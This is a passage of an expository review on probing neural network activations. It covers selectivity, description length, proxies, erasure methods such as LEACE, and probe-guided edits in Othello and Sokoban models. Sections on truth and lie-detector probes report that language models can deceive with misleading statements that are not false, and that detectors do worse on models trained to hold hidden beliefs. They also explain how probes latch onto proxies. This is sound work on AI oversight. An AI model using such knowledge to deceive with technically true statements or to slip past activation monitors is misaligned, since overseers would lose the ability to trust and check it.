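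Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first, but its selectivity with a linear probe is 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there rely more on word identity. If so, the second layer's small accuracy lead over the untrained network understates the effect of training.

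Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. But the untrained network scored 20.6, so high selectivity is not enough to show that training produced the encoding. Low selectivity can also mislead. In the two-bit example, adding the third number lets a linear probe fit any labelling of the four possible inputs, including a random one, so its selectivity is zero. That is a fair warning, but selectivity would also be zero if the third number were Y itself, because a linear probe could still fit every labelling.

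Pimentel and colleagues object that the best way to solve the control task is to look each word up in a table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. Its method prompts the language model for the labels instead of using a conventional classifier. Accuracy on random tags was 74.5%, only about 20 points lower than on real ones. This gave the method the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although an earlier test in the same paper had pointed the other way. The activations probably help with random tags by making the word easy to identify.

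*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls in theory and gave matching results in practice, so the choice between them makes little difference. It matters more that the random labels match the shortcut a probe might take. Word identity is the obvious shortcut for parts of speech, but Belinkov notes that the choice is less clear for properties of whole sentences.

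*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning models. Its probes predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can't use position to tell those activations apart. All 50 main probes beat the stricter control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a game-playing agent, a natural variable to control for would be location on the board, because boxes pass through some squares much more often than others.

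### Description length

Accuracy records how well a probe does in the end and ignores how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined the two into one number. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Their "online code" works like this:

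1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 0.1 costs about 3.3.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with batches of roughly doubling size until Bob has all the labels.

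The description length is the total number of bits, and it is short if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples. A second method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights to the bits needed to transmit the labels. A property that only a complicated probe can read therefore gets a long code even if the probe is accurate.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the probe got 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy alone the vectors would seem to encode random tags better than parts of speech. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer the gap was much wider, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Sending the tags without a probe would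 take about 5,100 kilobits. The variational method also prunes the probe as it trains. On the same contextual layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

They repeated the comparison on the fixed word vectors with ten different probe designs. Accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight of them, and description length in none. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another part-of-speech experiment, on the first contextual layer, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and an online code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the untrained network. But for coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter for the untrained network.

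Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) objects that the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher treats as likely beforehand, and that someone could choose these assumptions to favour a particular probe. The online code needs no explicit assumptions about the weights, but its length depends on the probe design and training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on.

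### The dispute over probe size

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They reason that the mutual information between the activations and the probed property Y is at least H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy, so every probe gives a lower bound and the best probe gives the tightest one. They also reject the usual worry that a strong probe might "learn the task" instead of reading the representation, because the two are the same in terms of mutual information.

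The inequality is sound, but it concerns how much information is present, and the data-processing inequality already largely settles that question. The paper concedes that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the network, and it recommends that future work concentrate on defining ease of extraction.

Strong probes are still the right choice when the concern is that someone could recover a property from the activations. If a company wants to know whether a speech model's activations reveal who is talking, a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that they don't, because a stronger probe might still identify the speaker.

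Advocates of weak probes want to know what information is easy to decode from a network's activations. A probe that can compute very little has to rely on computation the network has already done. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason for using linear probes to look for directions and angles in language models. Non-linear probes scored higher in its preliminary tests, but the comparisons between models and between layers came out the same. Such agreement is reassuring, but researchers have to check for it in each case.

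Relying only on the simplest probes can also mislead. *Pareto Probing* shows that if researchers care only about what very simple probes can extract, the best representation of a word is often a one-hot code, a long list of zeros with a single 1 to mark which word it is. This code would then seem to encode more grammar than BERT, because the word's identity is the most useful clue for simple tasks and a one-hot code presents it in the plainest possible form. The paper proposes training probes of many sizes, plotting their accuracy against their complexity, and keeping each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. Researchers can then compare representations by the whole curve. The paper also recommends harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence, on which BERT had a large advantage over fixed word vectors.

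A weak probe can also miss important information. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word in a sentence each other word depends on, a simple bilinear probe scored 89.0% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The larger probe's selectivity was slightly negative, so memorisation might explain some of its lead, but Hewitt and Liang thought the bilinear probe couldn't extract some of the grammatical information. A weak probe might also miss an agent's goal if the network encodes it non-linearly.

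A weak probe with an input baseline is usually the better starting point for testing whether a network has learned to plan. A strong probe can learn to do the planning itself, so a high score would not by itself show that the network plans.

### What "linearly decodable" implies about later layers

Network layers take weighted sums, as linear probes do, so a unit in the next layer *could* use the probe's weights to compute a linearly decodable property in one step. But the next layer's actual weights might not use the probe's direction at all, and the property might be a by-product, as Y was in the three-number layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a standard error in the field to treat linear decodability as evidence that a network computes something, because a probe measures what can be decoded from the activations, which can differ from what the network computes.

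A high score also doesn't mean that the property accounts for much of the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average over classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores are not on a common scale, so they don't show that speaker identity is the more important of the two. The researchers instead predict the activations from a list of properties, remove one property at a time, and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. This puts the properties on one scale, but it doesn't show what later layers do with them.

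Inferring that a property is decodable because the model uses it is safer than the reverse, but only if the model uses it linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if a linear step reads a property from a transformer's activations, what it reads must lie in the same directions in every context. Transformers have several such steps, including the last one before the output, which may be why linear probes work on them so often. The theorem doesn't cover properties that only a non-linear step reads.

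Saurez and colleagues tested that gap by replacing the final linear step of a two-layer transformer with a small non-linear network and training the whole model on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some runs with different random starting weights, the model arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs and no others. A network can therefore make good use of information that a linear probe mostly misses. Most layers in a standard transformer contain a similar non-linear step, so a planner could hold the parts of a route separately in one layer and combine them in the next. A linear probe for the finished route might then fail on the earlier layer, even though that layer held everything needed to build the route.

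## Which property a probe has learned to detect

Researchers name a probe after its labels, so a probe fitted to sentences marked "true" and "false" is called a truth probe. But it is fitted only to separate the two groups, so it may instead detect a proxy, which is another property that accompanies the intended one in the training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can get a perfect score by detecting grass. It may then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

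Testing the probe on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because the cows in them also stand on grass. Baselines and control tasks might not reveal it either. If the trained network represents grass, a probe that detects grass can score higher on that network than on an untrained one, and much higher with the real labels than with random ones.

### How labels mislead

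Sometimes a label correlates with another property of the input. Lie detectors are prone to this problem because the easiest way to collect lies is to tell a model to lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that the training data for several lie detectors has system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that predict the label. A probe could score well on such data by detecting the instruction to lie.

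A label can also record a consequence of the intended property rather than the property itself. For example, researchers might label an agent's plans by its later moves, but those moves may have causes other than a plan. Falsehood is a similarly imperfect proxy for deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A car dealer does the same by answering a question about a past crash with "it passed its inspection last month". A probe that detects only falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

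Other labels are so coarse that they put different internal states in the same class. A model that writes that the Earth is flat might be mistaken, lying, or role-playing a flat-earther at the user's request. If all three cases are labelled "false", the probe's score can't show which state the probe responds to.

### Truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann probed LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer language model, using true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell had compiled on subjects such as animals, chemical elements and companies. Their probes were small non-linear networks that read the activation near the end of each statement. When they tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, so the probes had apparently learned to detect something that held across subjects.

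They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. "Extended" probes also trained on the plain statements about the tested subject and on negated statements about the other subject. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Layer | Facts, plain | Facts, negated | Facts, negated (extended) | Companies, plain | Companies, negated | Companies, negated (extended) |
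|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Five of the six original probes did worse than guessing on negated statements, which narrows down what they were detecting. One proxy Levinstein and Herrmann suggest is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that would label every negated statement false and score about 50%. A probe that scores 37% must be tracking something that stays the same when negation reverses a statement's truth. That could be whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "doesn't".

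Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and fits a probe to lower this penalty:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the plain and the negated statement. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is near 0. A probe that detects truth would do well on both terms, but so would one that gives 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one. The probes mostly learned to separate plain statements from negated ones. On the last layer they gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and their accuracy was 55%. The standard adjustment for hiding the grammatical difference between the two kinds of statement had failed.

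Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes contested ones, such as the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. Most of the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, found in textbooks and easy to check online. More data of the same kind would not make a probe detect truth rather than one of these other properties.

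### Whether a proxy is still informative

In the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) replies that this worry is legitimate but not a reason to give up on probes. He argues that if activations carry information about a proxy that correlates with truth, they also carry some information about truth. He compares this to the visual cortex, where cells respond directly to patterns of light on the retina and the brain treats their firing as information about objects. If every probe fails, he says, researchers have strong though defeasible evidence that the activations contain neither the property nor its proxies.

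A proxy is informative, but how much it helps depends on where it correlates with the property it stands for. Patterns of light indicate objects in nearly every situation an animal meets, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann's proxy stopped indicating truth on statements containing "not". That limit matters little to a researcher who only wants to know whether the activations contain anything related to truth, but it is a problem for one who wants to detect lies in unfamiliar situations, where the correlation might break.

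### Truth probes since 2025

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They think the inconsistency lay in the language model, and that simple probes work when the model represents truth consistently. They fitted four kinds of probe to plain statements on each of six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

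Bao and colleagues also randomised the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. On statements about animals, the probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not working out the answers by themselves. They could still have been detecting a proxy, because training could also have taught the model which words belong together.

What a probe detects also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But on negated versions, the AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that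 reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, against 10% for a general direction that works with or without "not". At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more.

These explanations are compatible. Bao and colleagues chose one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was close to the point where the two directions are equally strong, so a probe on a later layer might have passed on more subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of an older model, so their result is unlikely to come from probing too early a layer.

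Even in later layers, a probe fitted to simple facts doesn't detect correctness in general. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted to these statements had an AUC of 0.82, but one fitted to a two-city version had an AUC of only 0.57. The model can check the two-city statements without counting, so a probe fitted to them may have relied on that shortcut. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also changed the probes' weights, so much that the old and new directions were almost perpendicular.

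Von Klinski and colleagues looked for particular proxies in eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. They built three datasets in which a suspected proxy and the truth point in opposite directions:

- *Likelihood.* Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. Here the prompt contains examples answered wrongly under a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
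- *Persona belief.* The system prompt gives the model a character to play, such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. It doesn't tell the model to state that belief.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones.

All eight probes failed at least one test. Many also failed on answers models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answers conflict with the instructions. This probe passed all three tests and was best at separating true from false answers in the role-play data. That is encouraging, but the same researchers designed the probe and the tests,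 and there may be proxies they didn't think of.

Whether the role-play result counts as a failure also depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by that standard, but it might suit a researcher who wants to find out which character a model has adopted.

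The UK government's AI Security Institute found that, across 31 models, its lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to have hidden beliefs. We would expect this if the detectors partly detected the prompting, although models trained in this way may also differ in other ways.

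### Proxies for language proficiency

The same problem arises with probes for properties other than truth and lying. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether language models represent a writer's proficiency in the language of a text. They used about 6,000 learners' essays from nine collections in seven languages, each graded on the European scale from beginner to advanced. They fitted five kinds of probe to the activations of seven models and scored them by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between predicted and actual grades. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large errors more heavily than small ones.

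The probes' average score was 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections. It fell to 0.379 when each collection in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

A probe could predict grades in the mixture fairly well by identifying each essay's collection from its language or topic, without assessing the quality of the writing. All but 31 of the 806 Italian essays were at the second or third level, while all but one of the 488 essays in one English collection were at the third level or above.

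Such proxies may explain only part of the drop, however. Five of the seven languages appear in only one collection, so leaving that collection out also means testing on a new language. The collections also used different grading methods, so some of the disagreement could come from the grades. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan have good evidence that the probes found no general measure of proficiency, but they don't have good evidence that the models lack a separate measure for each language.

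### Reversing the prediction

If researchers already suspect a particular proxy, they can use what Shen and colleagues call an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a list of properties, leaving out one at a time. Shen and colleagues used it to compare speaker identity and speech sounds. If a property is only a stand-in for another on the list, leaving it out should make the predictions almost no worse, because the other property is still there to predict from.

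Shen and colleagues used this to check whether grammar probes detect only word identity. For BERT and two speech models, removing the grammatical properties from the list made the prediction worse, even when vectors for the words themselves stayed on it. So word identity doesn't seem to explain everything. But the grammatical properties included a word's position and the length of the sentence, which may account for some of the difference.

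The method also revealed an extreme case of a property that a probe can detect but that hardly shapes the activations. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, leaving out information about speech sounds barely affected how well the top layers' activations could be predicted, yet a conventional probe could still recover the sounds from those activations with reasonable accuracy.

An encoding probe can only account for properties that the researcher has included, and its results depend on how many numbers represent each property.

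### A player with no forethought

For planners, the most important proxy is the situation that the plan is about. In a hypothetical game, each board has a single obstacle, somewhere in the column above the player. The player's network receives the whole board, but its moves depend only on the square directly above the player. It moves up if that square is free and left if it is blocked. If the obstacle is five squares above, the player moves up four times and then left.

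A researcher records many games and labels each starting board by whether the fifth move was to the left. The label is 1 exactly when the obstacle is in the fifth square, so a linear probe with one large weight, on that square, can get a perfect score on any layer that still holds a copy of the board. The researcher could truthfully report that the player's activations predict its move five steps ahead, even though the network represents no move beyond the next one.

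A baseline probe on the raw board would catch this case, because it would also get a perfect score. The baseline is less helpful if the network has processed the board. For example, a layer might compute the distance to the nearest obstacle, perhaps because that was useful for something else in training. The fifth move could then be easier to read from that layer than from the pixels, even though the player still had no plan. Similarly, a probe for how good a position is could rely on something as simple as a count of squares.

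An encoding probe, which predicts activations from candidate features, also would not settle which property a probe has learned to detect. If a player follows a fixed rule, the board fully determines its future moves, so adding those moves to a complete enough list of board features would not improve the prediction, even if the player really plans. If the list is incomplete, the moves might improve the prediction only because they stand in for a missing feature.

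### Separating a proxy from its target

The most direct test uses data in which the property and its proxy give different answers, as in von Klinski and colleagues' three datasets. A score well below chance is then strong evidence that the probe detects the proxy. In the player example, a researcher could remove the obstacle after the third move. The player without forethought would continue upwards. A player that had stored the whole route and no longer checked the board would still turn left on the fifth move, which would be hard to explain without a plan. Continuing upwards would be weaker evidence that the player has no plan, because a planner that revises its route after every move would do the same.

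Matched pairs hold the suspected proxy fixed while the target changes. Von Klinski and colleagues placed a true and a false answer after the same character's instructions, so the instructions no longer predicted the label. For a planner, the pair might be two boards that look the same near the player but differ in one distant wall, which makes the upward route a dead end on one of them. If the planner's first move differs between the boards, its decision depends on the distant wall, which rules out the next-square rule. The planner might still have learned to associate that pattern of walls with that move, without working out the route.

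Both of these tests require someone to think of the proxy first. Testing the probe on new kinds of cases, such as negated statements or a collection of essays left out of training, can expose proxies that nobody had in mind. These cases have to differ in more than subject, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes transferred well from one subject to another but still failed on negation. A failure doesn't prove that the probe learned a proxy, because the network may represent the same property differently in the new cases, as the five-city statements suggest.

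A probe's readings should also be consistent with one another. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) probes statements that follow an affirmed or negated premise, and argues that a probe with incoherent verdicts has not revealed what the model believes. Likewise, a plan probe should predict moves that form a possible route. But coherent readings do not prove that a probe has detected a belief or a plan. A negation detector satisfied the requirements of Contrast-Consistent Search, and a probe that reads the board could predict, without inconsistency, the entire route of the player that does not plan ahead.

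## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that detects exactly the intended property can mislead, because the network may never use that property. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the next layer's weights on the second are all zero. A probe can read the second number perfectly, but changing that number wouldn't affect the network's output. Belinkov attributes this problem to probing's two separate steps. Researchers first train the network and then fit the probe, whose score doesn't depend on the network's outputs.

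A game-playing network could store a route in this way and choose its moves by some other method. The stored route might match its moves in familiar levels, but researchers would have no reason to expect it to do so in new ones.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can encode information that does not help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help, and others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. A small non-linear probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing scores 50%. For one type of recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-only version and 82.9% on the mixed version. In parallel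 tests of whether the subject or the object was singular or plural, the probe's scores for the two versions of that network also differed by less than one percentage point.

The networks had started from pretrained word vectors, which already held much of this information. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but varying tense in training again made little difference.

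A simpler experiment ruled out hidden uses for the property. The network's task was to determine whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c*, which was irrelevant to the task, into a random half of the strings. A probe still detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less information about the *c*, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

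These were small networks, and none was a transformer, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a high probe score doesn't establish that a network uses the property. A high score may still be a clue that it does. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which the model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length. To find out whether a particular network uses a property, researchers have to interfere with the property and observe the effect.

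### Removing the property

If a network relies on a property, deleting it from the activations should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the commonest class.
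4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare its output with the original.

For a probe with weights w, the second step replaces h with h − w(h · w)/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the toy layer with h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5), both h · w and ‖w‖² are 2.5, so the result is h − w = (0.5, −1.5), whose dot product with w is zero. One round is often not enough, because another probe may find the property along a different direction.

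Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model then predicted words. BERT started at about 94% accuracy because it could see the words it was predicting. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies are in percent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
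|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information harmed them a great deal. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final", as one might expect of a model that could no longer distinguish grammatical categories. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because deleting them meant removing 738 directions, which is most of the layer, and random removal did almost as much harm.

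Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that probe accuracy does not always predict that effect.

### Exact linear erasure

Removing hundreds of directions to delete one property makes it hard to know what else was removed. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to remove far fewer. The method is based on a theorem that a linear probe can do no better than ignoring its input, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

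One half of the proof shows that if all the classes have the same mean activation, a linear probe can do no better than giving every example the same logit, which it could do without using the activations. This is because the probe's average logit over a class equals its logit at the class's mean activation, and with a convex penalty, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at that average logit.

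The method, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that vary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property there is at most one such direction, because two classes have only one difference between their means.

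*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. Elazar and colleagues' method removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags slightly readable, whereas LEACE removed 17 and left nothing that a linear probe could read. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE did little damage before layer 8, and its effect peaked at layer 11, so the earlier peak probably came from damage to other information. Elazar and colleagues had also identified layer 11 as the most important one for parts of speech in unmasked words, after subtracting the effect of random removal to account for the harm that any deletion does.

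Because LEACE changes the activations so little, researchers can apply it at every layer in turn, which stops later layers from rebuilding the erased property. Erasing part-of-speech information this way in LLaMA 7B raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so anyone who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

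Even the LEACE figures may be too high for some models. Three of the four Pythia models in the experiment ended up predicting text worse than a baseline that uses word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only its grammatical categories should still be able to use context to improve its predictions, so part of the damage was probably a general malfunction.

Erasure also has a more basic limit, because a property can survive it in a form that only non-linear readers can use. In the two-bit layer from the discussion of usable information, the property is whether the bits a and b differ. The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5) both when they differ, as in (0, 1) and (1, 0), and when they match, as in (0, 0) and (1, 1). By the theorem there is nothing to erase, so LEACE leaves the layer unchanged, and a non-linear next layer can still compute the property. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a property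 from every possible non-linear reader, without destroying the rest of the activation, is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

The guarantee doesn't even cover every linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't force AUC to chance, because AUC depends on rankings. If one class has the scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every score in the other class is 0, both means are zero, but the AUC is 0.75. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Two classes can have equal means overall but different means within each part of the data, and a network that can tell the parts apart may be able to use the difference.

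### Editing the property

Researchers can also change a property to a different value instead of deleting it. This is a more demanding test because the network has to respond in a specific way, not just perform worse.

The best-known example is the Othello-GPT experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The network learned to continue a list of moves with a legal move by training on 20 million random games. Its training data included no boards, but a non-linear probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe's error rate at the best layer was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

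To test whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues tried to change the colour of one square on it. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation until the probe read the altered board, starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later one. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error.

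The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the answers for those boards from its training games, so it had to be working out legal moves from something like a board.

Li and colleagues found that linear probes had error rates above 20%, and concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels caused these high error rates. The network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, rather than which are black. A linear probe reached more than 99% accuracy in the later layers with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", against about 75% with "black", "white" and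 "empty".

The two-bit example explains the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its colour is therefore the exclusive or of two things the network represents, whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute that. A linear eraser fitted to black and white over whole games would probably leave the "mine" and "yours" directions largely intact, because discs of each colour switch between "mine" and "yours" as the turns alternate, so the averages would cancel out.

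With the right labels, editing became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation at each layer. Adding the "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc into the player's lowered the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc lowered them from 2.73 to 0.02. Success with simple addition is better evidence than success with gradient descent through a non-linear probe, because a simpler edit has fewer ways to do something unintended.

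Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and that their board features were very similar. An internal board is therefore not unique to Othello-GPT, although similar features alone don't show that the models use them in the same way.

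### The smallest edit that changes a reading

Adding a fixed amount has a drawback. It may be too little for an activation that starts far from the desired reading, and needless for one that is already there. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead look for the closest activation whose product with the probe's weights p is at least a chosen value α. The answer is

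h' = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

The bracket after "max" holds the shortfall, which is how far the current reading is below α. If there is no shortfall, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise it moves the activation along p, the shortest way to raise the reading, until the reading is α.

Take the toy layer again, with h = (2, −1), p = (1.5, 0.5) and α = 5:

- The current reading is h · p = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the shortfall is 2.5.
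- The squared length is ‖p‖² = 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5.
- The edit therefore adds p exactly once, and h' = (3.5, −0.5).
- The new reading is 5.25 − 0.25 = 5, as intended.

The formula leaves out the probe's bias, which was −1 in this example. With the bias included, the edit raises the logit from 1.5 to 4 and the probe's probability from 0.82 to 0.98.

If h starts at (−2, 1) instead, the reading is −2.5 and the shortfall is 7.5. The formula adds p three times, giving (2.5, 2.5), which again has a reading of 5. Adding p once would raise the reading only to 0. For a probe with several classes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the logits of the other classes to zero, so the edited activation doesn't indicate two directions of movement at once.

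The researcher still has to choose α carefully, because too low a value may have no effect and too high a value can make the network act at random. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best for each probe, which is reasonable for finding out whether an effect exists. They then measured how often the Sokoban agent acted as the edit directed. The rate differed greatly between probes, even though all of them could predict the agent's future behaviour.

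### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network doesn't use the property. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, which are both 1 or both −1 on every training example, and the output depends only on the sign of a. In a planner, a might represent the next push and b the square where the box will end up, if the first always implied the second in the training levels.

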